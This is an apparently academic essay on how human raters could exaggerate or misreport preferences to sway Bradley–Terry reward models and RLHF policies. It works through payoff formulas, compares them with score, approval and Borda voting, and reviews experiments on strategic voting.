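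Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the general version for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They calculate how the weights change when the training data include slightly more of one rater's answers to one pair. The change is the rater's choice rate minus the model's predicted rate, multiplied by the difference in features between the two responses, then rescaled by a matrix that reflects how firmly the rest of the data determine each weight. With a single feature and a difference of one unit, this reduces to (x − w) / (w(1 − w)), where x is the rater's choice rate, w is the model's predicted rate, and 1 / (w(1 − w)) is again the slope of the logit. At w = 0.52, the value is 0.72 for the honest rater and 1.92 for one who always chooses A, so each additional label from the exaggerating rater moves the weight about 2.7 times as far on average.

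With many pairs and a limited number of weights, the model cannot match every pair's win rate, so the formula g = logit(w) is only an approximation. Training sets the prediction errors to zero only on average, with each error weighted by the difference in features, so an error on one pair can offset an error on another. Halpern and colleagues describe cases with linear rewards in which every annotator prefers one response and the fitted model still gives it the lower reward. An exaggerated preference for formality could therefore also shift the rewards of responses that differ in other ways, possibly in a direction the rater would not like.

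Training a neural reward model usually changes the features along with the weights. The linear calculation still explains why labels on one pair affect similar responses, but it can't give the size of the effect in a particular network.

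## When the rater gains, and how much

Always choosing A widens the reward gap in its favor, but the rater gains only if the wider gap changes what the trained policy writes. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a rater's payoff as the average value to that rater of the responses the policy produces. They contrast this with earlier work in which raters care only about the estimated reward. The payoffs below are calculated from this definition and the formulas for w, g and the policy.

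### Two responses

Write u for the rater's utility and π(A) for the probability that the policy writes A. If the policy can write only A or B, the rater's payoff is

π(A) × u(A) + (1 − π(A)) × u(B) = u(B) + π(A) × d.

Training can change only π(A), so a rater with a positive d wants π(A) to be as high as possible. Choosing A more often raises w, which raises g, which raises the policy's odds of writing A. Always choosing A is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it gives the rater the highest payoff regardless of how the other raters answer.

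In the running example (s = 0.1, q = 0.5, p = 0.7), suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, π(A) equals w, so always choosing A raises π(A) from 0.52 to 0.55 and the rater's payoff by 0.03 × 0.85 = 0.025. With β = 0.1, always choosing A raises π(A) from 0.69 to 0.88 and the payoff by 0.162, more than six times as much.

In this example, the gain peaks at a β of about 0.09 and eventually disappears as β falls further. At β = 0.01, the policy writes A more than 99.9% of the time even if the rater is honest, so exaggerating gains the rater almost nothing. When β is very small, the policy nearly always writes whichever response has the higher reward, so exaggeration matters only if it changes which response that is. For this rater, that happens when the others choose A between 44.4% and 47.8% of the time. At q = 0.47 and β = 0.01, the policy writes A 6% of the time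 if the rater answers honestly and almost always if the rater always chooses A. The gain is 0.80, close to the maximum possible of 0.85.

The other raters' choices therefore affect the policy and the reward differently. The reward gap moves furthest when the others already agree. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the rater's gain is 0.025 for any q, because π(A) equals w. With β = 0.1, the gain is 0.094 at q = 0.4, 0.162 at q = 0.5 and 0.007 at q = 0.6. At q = 0.2 or 0.8 it is below 0.0001.

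Halpern and colleagues note that how strongly training promotes a response depends on the reference policy as well as on the annotators' choices. If the reference policy writes A only 1% of the time and β = 1, always choosing A raises π(A) from 1.08% to 1.22%, and the rater gains about 0.001.

### Which raters gain most

With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the gain is the increase in w multiplied by d:

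gain = s(1 − p) × logit(p).

As the preference gets stronger, the first factor (the rater's room to exaggerate) shrinks and the second (how much the rater cares) grows. The table gives the gain for s = 0.1 and q = 0.5.

| Honest choice rate p | Utility gap d | Gain at β = 1 | Gain at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.067 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.162 |
| 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.028 | 0.161 |
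| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.022 | 0.108 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

At β = 1, the derivative of (1 − p) × logit(p) with respect to p is 1/p − logit(p), which is zero at the peak, p ≈ 0.78. At β = 0.1, the peak is at about 0.74. Raters who would honestly choose A about three times in four therefore have the most to gain.

Constant choice is the best strategy for every such rater, but it can lower their average payoff if all of them adopt it. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer A, with p = 0.6, and 40% strongly prefer B, with p = 0.1. Honest answers give w = 0.40. If everyone exaggerates, each rater's answers show only which response they prefer, and w rises to 0.60. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, each rater who prefers A gains 0.08 and each rater who prefers B loses 0.44. The average payoff falls by 0.13, assuming we can add utilities across raters when each is measured in units of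 that rater's own noise. The raters who prefer B lose even though they exaggerate too, and they would lose slightly more if they stopped.

These results assume that the rater's payoff is proportional to how often the policy writes A, that the policy reaches the optimum of its training objective, and that there are enough labels for the fit to match w. They also assume that the rater's share of the comparisons stays the same whatever they answer. If the managers drop raters whose answers look suspicious, or give more work to those who look consistent, always choosing the favored response has a further disadvantage or advantage that the formula leaves out.

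### A rater who wants a mixture

A rater might want the policy to write A 70% of the time rather than as often as possible, because they like variety or think A suits seven users in ten. Their payoff is highest when π(A) equals some target b, here 0.7, and falls on either side of it.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, study a vote with the same structure. Each voter names a number between 0 and 1, the outcome is the weighted average, and each voter wants it to land on a personal target. Their examples are taxes whose payers decide where the money goes. French firms, for instance, can divide a training tax among schools, and small firms typically give it all to one. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the rater's choice rate plays the part of the vote and s the part of the voter's weight. The best response is to report

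(b − (1 − s)q) / s,

or 1 if this is above 1, or 0 if it is below 0. The rater reports whatever brings the pool exactly to the target, and goes to the limit if the target is out of reach. For b = 0.7 and s = 0.1:

| Others' choice rate q | Value of the formula | Best report | Pooled win rate w | w if the rater reports 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.718 |
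| 0.80 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

In the last row, the rater's best strategy is to choose B every time, although they want the policy to write A more often than B. The report lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when the others choose A between 66.7% and 77.8% of the time. Outside that range, a rater who wants a mixture gives the same answer every time, just like one who wants only A or only B. The rater with a constant d is the special case b = 1, where the formula always gives at least 1.

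The rater's best report also depends on β. At β = 0.1, a policy that writes A 70% of the time requires w = 0.521, not 0.70. If the others split evenly, the best report is 0.71, which happens to be almost the honest rate from the running example.

Renault and Trannoy also work out what happens when every voter responds optimally to the others. The outcome is unique. Voters whose target is above it vote 1 and voters whose target is below it vote 0, so only someone whose target equals the outcome might vote in between. In a large population, the outcome is the number y for which the weighted share of voters with targets above y equals y. Suppose 71 raters in 100 want the policy to write A 71% of the time, and the other 29 never want A. The average target is 0.50. The 71 always choose A and the 29 always choose B, so w is 0.71. The first group gets the rate it wants, and the second wants a lower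 rate but already never chooses A.

That example is close to the worst case for an average target of 0.5. If the average target is μ, Renault and Trannoy prove that the outcome lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. At μ = 0.5, the outcome is therefore at most about 0.21 from the average. Under majority vote, the outcome would be the median target, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Renault and Trannoy describe 0.21 as the largest distance for any average, but their bounds allow 0.25 when μ is 0.25 or 0.75. If half the voters want 0 and half want 0.5, the average is 0.25 and the outcome is 0.5. In their model, voters with targets near the middle have the advantage because they have more room to exaggerate. A voter who wants 0.5 can exaggerate by 0.5, while one who wants 0.9 can exaggerate upward by only 0.1.

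These bounds are less reassuring for reward training than they look, because they limit the distance between the outcome and the average *target*, not the average honest choice rate. The target and the choice rate are the same only if raters want the policy to write A as often as they would choose it. If every rater has p = 0.55 and wants as much of A as possible, honest answers give w = 0.55 and exaggerated ones give w = 1. In Renault and Trannoy's terms, w = 1 involves no distortion, since every rater's target was 1.

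### Three or more responses

Real policies can write a huge number of different responses, and with more than two, constant choice can make the rater worse off. Suppose the reward of A rises by a small amount δ while the other rewards stay put, with β = 1. A's probability gets a boost of δπ(A), and rescaling takes this from all the responses in proportion to their current probabilities. The rater therefore gives up responses of average value and gets A instead. If ū is the policy's average utility to the rater, the payoff changes by δπ(A)(u(A) − ū). Lowering the reward of B has the opposite effect, so raising r(A) by δ and lowering r(B) by δ changes the payoff by about

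δ × [π(A)(u(A) − ū) − π(B)(u(B) − ū)].

For other values of β, the change is this amount divided by β. Promoting A over B helps the rater only if the first term in the brackets is larger than the second, which may not be true even if the rater prefers A to B.

Suppose a rater values C at 2, A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average utility is 1.2, so A and B are both below average. The first term is 0.4 × (0.5 − 1.2) = −0.28 and the second is 0.1 × (0 − 1.2) = −0.12. The difference is −0.16, so the rater loses about 0.16 in average utility per unit of shift. With a shift of 0.1, C falls from 50% to 48.4%, A rises from 40% to 42.8%, and B falls from 10% to 8.8%. The extra A mostly replaces C, the rater's favorite. The rater would do better to choose B over A, even though B is the worst of the three.

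In the opposite case, a rater promotes a rare favorite over a common second choice. Let A be worth 2 with probability 0.1, B worth 1.5 with probability 0.4, and C worth nothing with probability 0.5. The average is 0.8, and the two terms are 0.12 for A and 0.28 for B, so the rater again loses 0.16 per unit. Choosing A over B takes probability away from B, and much of that probability goes to C.

The calculation assumes that an extra win for A over B moves the two rewards by equal amounts in opposite directions, which is roughly true if raters compare all the pairs equally often. Suppose that, in the first case, the other raters compared C only with A. Those comparisons fix the gap between A and C, so extra wins for A over B can only push B down, and the rater gains 0.12 per unit. If the others compared C only with B, the extra wins can only push A up, and the rater loses 0.28 per unit. The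 same answers can therefore help or harm the rater, depending on which pairs the other raters compared.

When the reward depends on features that responses share, exaggerating a preference between two responses can also change how often the policy writes a third. Suppose again that the reward is a weight multiplied by how formal a response is. B is casual, A is one unit more formal, and C is a stilted response three units more formal than B. The policy writes each a third of the time. By always choosing A over B, the rater in the running example raises the weight by 0.12. The policy's odds of A against B go up by 13%, as intended, but C's share rises from 33.3% to 40.3% and A's falls to 31.7%. If the rater wanted slightly more formal answers and dislikes stilted ones, exaggerating has made the policy worse for them.

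In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, adding a comparison that A won, with a small weight, never reduces the fitted gap between A and B. This covers both Bradley–Terry reward models and DPO. But no such guarantee holds in general for A's own reward or for the probability that the policy writes A. When they trained six Llama models with DPO, some training steps lowered the score of the chosen response and some raised the score of the rejected one. They warn that this may give annotators a reason to misreport. The problem comes from generalizing across responses. According to *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025), the classic Bradley–Terry model, which gives each alternative its own score, guarantees that a reported preference never counts against the preferred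 alternative, but most deployed preference-learning methods do not.

A voter who wants to promote one language model on a public leaderboard can do better by sometimes voting for the worse option. These leaderboards ask users to compare two anonymous models' answers and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 votes from one such site to simulate a voter of this kind. The voter chooses the promoted model whenever it appears and otherwise chooses the worse model, which lowers the ratings of the promoted model's rivals. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes lifted many models by two or three places. This voter cares about one model's rank and not about an average utility, so the payoffs differ from a rater's, but the reason for voting against the better option is similar to the one in the first example.

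### Proofs that misreporting pays

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from several raters reward misreporting. Unlike the pooled fit, the first estimates each rater's reward function from their own labels. It then picks the policy with the highest total estimated reward, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. The proofs assume that each rater supplies enough labels for perfect estimates and that the policy writes the best response, as it would if β were close to zero.

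The example in Proposition 3.3 has two raters and two responses. Response *a* has half a unit each of two features, and response *b* has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The first rater values only the first feature and the second rater only the second, each with a weight of 1. If both report honestly, their reported values add up to 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so the policy writes *a* and the first rater gets 0.5. If the first rater also claims to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the totals become 0.5 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so the policy writes *b* and the first rater gets 0.75.

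That rater invented a dislike, but exaggerating a real preference would also have worked. If they triple their true weight, the totals are 2 for *a* and 2.25 for *b*. To do this, they choose *b* over *a* 68% of the time instead of 56%.

The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the reward of the worst-served rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar invented dislike works there, in an example where the second rater values both features at 0.5. Tripling the true weight achieves nothing in this example, because the method favors whichever rater appears to be getting the least reward. The first rater can instead *understate* their preference by reporting half their true weight. They then look like the worse-served rater under *a*, and the method switches to *b*. Whether a rater gains by exaggerating therefore depends on how the method combines the raters' reports.

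Proposition 3.4 shows how much damage one rater can do to the others under the first method. Response *a* has only the first feature, which every rater but one values. Response *b* has a tiny amount ε of the second feature, which only the remaining rater values, and a large amount of a third feature that nobody values. If all the raters report honestly, the policy writes *a*. If the remaining rater claims to value the third feature as highly as the method allows, the policy writes *b*. That rater gains ε, while the raters' combined reward falls from about BL to ε, where B is the largest weight a rater can report and L is the largest size of a response's features.

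Suppose B and L are 1, ε is 0.1, and ten other raters each put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature. The combined reward is 0.99 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*. The strategic rater slightly prefers *b* and would honestly choose it 52.5% of the time. If they claim to value the third feature, they choose *b* 73% of the time, and its total reported reward rises to 0.995, just above the 0.99 for *a*. The rater doesn't care about the third feature, but on the pair *a* and *b* the false claim exaggerates a true preference.

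A pooled fit limits one rater's influence more tightly than adding separately estimated gaps does. Suppose ten raters each choose *a* 60% of the time. If an eleventh rater with an equal share of the pooled data always chooses *b*, the win rate of *b* rises only to 45%, so *a* keeps the higher reward. If the method instead adds separately estimated gaps, the ten raters' gaps total 4.05 in favor of *a*. One rater who chooses *b* 98.3% of the time cancels this total, and a rater who always chooses *b* outweighs it by as much as the cap on weights allows. Pooling averages choice rates, which can't exceed 1, whereas the separate estimates are logits, which have no upper limit of their own. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that methods immune to misreporting must give up some of the raters' combined reward.

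Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, reach the opposite conclusion in a different setting. A model's owner and the public take turns filtering the model's outputs by Bradley–Terry selection, and the model trains on what survives each round. The paper proves that neither party can gain by misreporting its preferences. The long-run outcome depends only on which outputs each party rates highest, and overstating a preference doesn't change that. But the payoff counts only the limit after infinitely many rounds. Over a limited number of rounds a party could still gain, since a wider reward gap discards more of the unwanted outputs each time. The two parties also filter separately, so neither contributes to a shared win rate that exaggeration could shift.

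### What the rater has to know

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of research on learned voting rules, An and Du (2026) write that contributors who understand the aggregation rule can influence outcomes through how they label and which comparisons they provide. The cases above differ greatly in how much contributors need to understand.

With two responses and a constant d, the rater needs to know only which response they prefer, because q, s, β and the reference policy don't change the best answer. A rater who wants a mixture needs to know all four, at least roughly, though knowing that the other raters are far from the target is enough to choose between always A and always B. Renault and Trannoy cite their earlier result that, in large populations, average voting leads to the same outcome whether or not voters know one another's targets. But that result concerns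 the final outcome, and a single rater who misjudges the others may still push the pool the wrong way.

When there are many possible responses, the rater would need to know how often the policy writes each kind and which pairs other people have compared. Raters who see two responses at a time have little access to either. The strategy in Proposition 3.4 also depends on knowing the features and the other raters' weights. The leaderboard voters face an easier problem, because they only have to work out which models wrote the two answers. Fleisig and colleagues matched answers to the right model with more than 80% precision for models with public weights, and about 40 to 50% for models available only through an interface. They found this was enough for their strategy.

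The size of the gain also affects whether exaggeration is worth planning. If the 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset contributed equally to the comparisons that matter, s would be 0.0044. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the rater with p = 0.7 would gain 0.001, and the policy would write A 0.13 percentage points more often, a change no rater could notice. The gain grows if others with the same preference also exaggerate, and 23 of the 227 doing so would together have the effect of s = 0.1.

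A rater who doesn't know the policy's exact probabilities can still sometimes tell whether always choosing A will help. If A is better than the model's typical answer and B is worse, the first term in the three-response formula is positive and the second is negative, so promoting A over B helps the rater as long as the rewards of other responses don't change. If both are better or both are worse than the typical answer, the rater can't tell from their own preference alone.

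## How far the comparison with score voting holds

Always choosing A resembles the familiar tactic of giving only the highest or lowest scores in score voting. In that system, each voter gives every candidate a number within fixed limits, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest average wins. Voters can use the middle of the scale to show a mild preference, but those who only want to influence the result rarely have a reason to.

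### Why graded ballots turn into approval ballots

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a voter values candidates A, B and C at 2, 1.9 and 0. An honest ballot might read 1, 0.95 and 0. The voter's scores matter only if the race is close enough for them to change the winner. In a large election, doubling the support one voter gives B roughly doubles the chance that it decides a close race. Let P(AB) be the chance that a small, fixed amount of extra support lifts B past A, and P(BC) the chance that it lifts B past C. To this voter, the extra support is worth

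1.9 × P(BC) − 0.1 × P(AB).

This formula does not depend on the score the voter has already given B, so B should get 1 if the value is positive and 0 if it is negative. This voter should therefore give B a 1 unless a close race between A and B is more than 19 times as likely as one between B and C. The same reasoning applies to every candidate, so the best ballot contains only ones and zeros, as in *approval voting*, where voters tick as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most ticks wins.

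*Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) works out which candidates a voter should tick. In its model, each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded, so voters can't be sure of the result. As the electorate grows, all close races become less likely, but some become so much less likely than others that a voter can ignore them. The voter then ticks every candidate they prefer to the expected winner and nobody they like less. They tick the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up.

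This rule uses only the order of the voter's preferences. If B is the expected winner and A the runner-up, the voter in the example ticks A alone, so B gets 0 although the voter values it almost as much as A. If C is the runner-up instead, B gets 1. Laslier also proves that if one candidate would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, that candidate wins when everyone votes this way.

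In *Preference intensity representation*, Núñez and Laslier (2014) show that two additive voting rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, up to a change of scale. Under an additive rule, each ballot gives points to the candidates and the points are summed. A ballot is *extremal* if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other available ballots. With three candidates and scores from 0 to 1, the extremal ballots give 1 to one or two candidates and 0 to the rest. The ballot (1, 0.7, 0) isn't extremal, because it is 70% of (1, 1, 0) plus 30% of (1, 0, 0). Approval voting has the same six extremal ballots, so a finer scale makes no difference in large elections if everyone votes strategically.

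The result doesn't hold for small electorates. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and a voter faces only two others, whose scores the voter knows add up either to 12 for A, 16 for B and 0 for C, or to 0 for A, 12 for B and 16 for C. The voter gives A 10 and C 0. If the voter gives B 5, A beats B by 22 to 21 in the first case, and B beats C by 17 to 16 in the second. Giving B 0 would let C win the second case, and giving B 10 would let B win the first. A middle score is best here because the voter knows the exact margins, which nobody does in a large election. *Overstating*, an earlier paper by Núñez and Laslier, reports that even with few voters, offering more grades does not significantly change which candidates can win.

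### With two responses, pooling is a form of score voting

For a single pair of responses, the honest choice rate works as a score between 0 and 1. A rater with p = 0.7 gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.3. The pooled win rate is the average score, and the fit gives the higher reward to the response with the higher average. A rater who always chooses A gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

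The only extreme ballots are "always A" and "always B", and an honest rater who chooses A 70% of the time is mixing the two. If a rater always wants the policy to produce A more often, choosing A every time is the best strategy however many raters there are, so the match with score voting does not require a large electorate. A rater who wants the policy to mix A and B may prefer a middle score, as in average voting.

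Suppose 60 raters would honestly choose A 55% of the time and 40 would choose it 5% of the time, and each rater supplies the same number of labels. A's pooled win rate is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, so B gets the higher reward. If everyone exaggerates, the 60 always choose A and the 40 always choose B, which raises A's win rate to 0.60, so A gets the higher reward. The last column of the table assumes a reference policy that writes A and B equally often.

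| Who exaggerates | Pooled win rate w | Reward gap g | Policy's share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | −0.62 | 0.2% |
| Only the 40 who prefer B | 0.33 | −0.71 | 0.1% |
| Only the 60 who prefer A | 0.62 | 0.49 | 99.3% |
| Everyone | 0.60 | 0.41 | 98.3% |

The 40 can do little to offset exaggeration by the other 60, because they already choose B 95% of the time. If the 40 stay honest, A takes the lead once 34 of the 60 exaggerate. If nobody exaggerated, the 60 would have to choose A 80% of the time for A to tie with B.

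### Majority or intensity

When everyone exaggerates, the pooled comparisons reflect how many raters prefer each response but not how strongly. When everyone answers honestly, B comes out ahead because the 60 raters who prefer A have a utility gap of only 0.20, while the 40 who prefer B have a gap of 2.94. The average gap across all raters is 1.06 in favor of B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where ignoring intensity does harm. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps most students slightly and badly hurts those who need the money. Suppose 80% of users each lose 0.1 when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% each gain 5. The average user gains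 0.92 from the mention, yet only 20% would choose the answer that includes it.

In that example, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each rater always chooses the response with the higher utility, so nobody exaggerates. They prove that no method that uses only such choices can always recover the order of the responses by average utility. This result also applies to a pool in which everyone exaggerates, because that pool produces the same kind of data. Fitting each rater separately doesn't help, because one rater's choices don't show preference strength either.

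The honest result also has weaknesses. It compares preference strengths between people, although each person's gap is in units of their own noise, so the 40 would gain influence just by choosing more consistently than the 60. Majority rule doesn't require this comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Honest pooling limits that danger because no rater can give a response more than 1. In the 60/40 example, it gives a gap of 0.62 in favor of B, well below the average utility gap of 1.06.

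The result from honest choices is the better one if choice rates measure how much people care. But it depends on the 60 raters with mild preferences not exaggerating them, and they are the ones who gain by exaggerating.

### With more responses, the fit resembles a Borda count

In score voting, the candidate with the highest average score wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that fitted rewards similarly rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average rate of winning against the other responses. The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often, that the data are unlimited, that the model can give each response any reward, and that a small penalty on the squared rewards keeps them finite.

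Training adjusts each response's reward until its predicted win rates against the other responses add up to the same total as its observed win rates, apart from a small correction for the penalty. The predicted total is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a response with a higher observed total must have a higher reward.

Each rater in effect scores each response by the average rate at which they choose it over the others. For example, a rater might value A, B and C at 2, 1.9 and 0. The last column shows what happens if this rater also chooses C over B, although they much prefer B.

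| Response | Utility | Honest average rate | Always choosing the favored response | Also choosing C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.5 |

The honest rates show that the rater likes B almost as much as A. If the rater always chooses the favored response, B ends up exactly halfway between A and C, as it would if the rater valued it at 1 or at 0.1. In score voting, by contrast, a strategic voter gives B either full marks or nothing. A rater making comparisons can't do either without reversing a true preference or varying their answers. Each comparison adds one win, so the three averages always sum to 1.5, and full marks for both A and B would require a sum of 2.

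Raters who always answer a pair the same way, and never contradict themselves, give the three responses scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 in one of six possible orders. Varying the answers can only produce mixtures of these six sets of scores. By Núñez and Laslier's condition, raters in a large pool who want a particular response to have the highest reward are therefore in the same position as voters in a Borda election, in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns points for its place.

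Borda voters can often gain more by ranking a strong rival last than by exaggerating. Suppose the rater in the table supplies a tenth of the labels for every pair, and the other raters choose A, B and C at average rates of 0.57, 0.65 and 0.28. With honest answers, B leads A by 0.65 to 0.58. If the rater always chooses the favored response, B still leads by 0.64 to 0.61. If the rater also chooses C over B, B falls to 0.59 and A wins. To do this, the rater must choose a response worth nothing to them over one worth 1.9, to promote one worth 2. This would also risk making C win if C were close to winning.

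With more than two responses, exaggeration doesn't always produce majority rule either. Suppose the 60 raters who prefer A and the 40 who prefer B also compare a response C, which everyone thinks is worse than B. The 60 rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. If everyone always chooses the favored response, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%, so it gets the higher reward. Without a penalty, the fitted gap is about 0.3, and the model predicts that A would win only 42% of its comparisons with B. Laslier's result implies that A would win under strategic approval voting.

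The 60 raters can put A back in front by always choosing C over B, which lowers B's average to 0.40 and raises C's to 0.50. To do this, they would have to know that C is in the dataset and how the other raters rank it. A response's average also depends on which responses the developers include. In score voting, adding a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' averages if voters keep their scores the same.

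### Differences between a label and a ballot

In an election, a vote changes the result only if the race is close. *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) cites an estimate that a single vote had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 1992 US presidential election. When the outcome is an average, every vote moves it. Training with β = 1 works like this, because each extra choice of A slightly raises the policy's share of A. A rater who exaggerates is therefore certain to gain, though the gain may be tiny.

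The mixture also leaves the losing side with a share of the responses. If everyone exaggerates in the 60/40 example, then with β = 1 and an even reference policy the trained policy still writes B 40% of the time, much as a proportional system gives a minority some of the seats. With β = 0.1, it writes B less than 2% of the time, which is closer to an election with a single winner. Exaggeration therefore resembles score voting most when β is small, and then one rater's labels may again make no visible difference unless the other raters' labels are nearly balanced.

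In score voting, anyone who sees a 7 out of 10 knows that the voter held back, and an official could count how many ballots use only the ends of the scale. A rater who sees a pair once can't give A a score of 0.7, only choose A with probability 0.7. On average, this has the same effect on the pool as a graded ballot, but the record shows only an A or a B, so one label can't show whether the rater exaggerated.

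Another difference is that a score voter who wants to exaggerate has to write a different number from the one that seems right, whereas a rater gives the extreme answer just by taking "which is better?" literally.

The two methods also differ in where their scales come from. A score ballot gives the top and bottom scores but doesn't define the numbers in between. A common way to fill it in honestly is to give the favorite the top score and the least liked candidate the bottom score, and place the rest in proportion. With two candidates, this produces the most extreme ballot, 1 and 0, however mild the preference is, so a voter can cast that ballot without exaggerating by that standard. People also use printed scales differently depending on how long they are and whether they allow negative grades.

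In the Bradley–Terry model, noise in the rater's choices gives every choice rate between 0 and 1 a definite meaning, so there is a clear standard for judging exaggeration as long as that noise is present. Another difference is that a score voter can honestly give a 10, whereas an honest rater's choice rate never quite reaches 1.

### Whether people exaggerate when it pays

Economists have tested average voting in laboratories, where they can set each participant's preferred outcome and compare it with their vote. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had participants vote on the quantity of a public good, which was set to the mean of the votes. They asked whether people would vote for the quantity that was best for them or misreport it, and what made misreporting more likely. Theory gave conflicting predictions about how large the bias would be.

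Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, ran a related experiment and regard their findings as consistent with Marchese and Montefiori's. They put 120 people, mostly students, into groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each person had an ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. In half the groups, the result was the average of the members' proposals. Under this rule, if the others also voted strategically, a participant whose ideal was 10, 65 and 25 would earn the most by proposing all 100 units for the second project.

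When honesty was not the equilibrium strategy, only 5.70% of votes matched the participant's true ideal. When participants didn't know each other's ideals, the share of honest votes fell from 21.05% in the first round to 2.34% in the fifth. Yet only 35.76% of votes were exactly the equilibrium vote, and 48.54% came within 10% of it. In a version where some participants had to back a project other than the one closest to their ideal, 10.83% of votes were equilibrium votes.

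The low share of honest votes overstates how much people exaggerated. The other groups used a version of the median that made honesty the equilibrium strategy for 18 of the 20 roles, but again few votes (18.96%) were honest. Many of those voters could misreport without changing the result, and some said they had tried to irritate the others. The equilibrium votes are better evidence of deliberate exaggeration. They show that a substantial minority exaggerate fully when the best vote is easy to find.

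People seem to behave strategically less often outside the laboratory. In a field experiment that Puppe and Rollmann reported in 2022, students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology could divide a budget between a student bike shop and a campus garden. They behaved strategically much less often than the laboratory studies had suggested.

Experiments with the Borda count test a different kind of misreporting. A Borda ballot is a ranking, and each place is worth a fixed number of points however strong the voter's preference. An honest Borda ballot therefore corresponds to always choosing the favored response, and misreporting means ranking options out of order. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, put 144 people into committees of three to vote on four options. One member of each committee knew the others' preferences, and in some sessions their votes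 as well. If the others voted honestly, this member could raise their own payoff from 9 to 14 thalers, the experiment's currency, by ranking their second choice last so that their first choice won instead.

Members who knew only the others' preferences made this switch in 11.1% and 16.7% of cases in two versions of the experiment. Those who also knew the others' votes manipulated the result in 50% and 52.4% of the cases where they could. When the votes were unknown, 47.22% of the informed members moved their second choice up instead, to guard against a worse result. Uninformed members, whose position is closest to a rater's, ranked the options honestly 75% of the time. Kube and Puppe also ran a version in which nobody had extra information, and 73% to 81% of ballots were honest, depending on the role.

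How much people care about their second choice also matters. In *Preference Intensity in Positional Voting*, Mata Pérez, Laruelle and colleagues (2014) had participants rank three options under rules that gave different numbers of points to second place. They also varied the prize participants got if their second choice won. Participants misreported less as the second-place points or the second-choice prize went up. This suggests that the rater who values A at 2 and B at 1.9 would be unlikely to choose C over B.

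These results suggest that raters would seldom reverse a true preference for strategic reasons, since they know little about the other raters' answers. Always choosing the favored response requires no such knowledge, so the experiments on averages are a better guide to that strategy. But participants in those experiments saw the result after every round and were paid according to it, and Puppe and Rollmann's participants became less honest over the rounds. Raters seldom see how their labels affect the policy, and their pay usually doesn't depend on its output. None of the experiments involved labels for a reward model, and the strategic raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' work and the leaderboard voters in Fleisig and colleagues' work are only theoretical or simulated.

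## What exaggeration does to the scale of the reward

Bradley–Terry rewards have no maximum, so a pool of raters who all exaggerate the same preference can increase the reward gap indefinitely. On a score ballot, the top score limits how much a voter can exaggerate.

### When every label goes the same way

Suppose every rater mildly prefers A to B, with p = 0.7, but always chooses A. The pooled win rate w is then 1, and the slope of the loss is σ(g) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss, so no finite gap fits best. With an infinite gap, the trained policy would write only A, whatever the KL coefficient β. Honest answers from the same raters would have given a gap of about 0.85, and twenty such answers would all favor A less than 0.1% of the time.

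Lester Ford gave the general condition for a finite fit in 1957. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states it as a requirement that, however one divides the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition using arrows drawn from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. The fit is finite and unique exactly when one can follow the arrows from any response to any other. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the comparisons connect all three responses, but no arrow leads back to A, so there is no finite fit.

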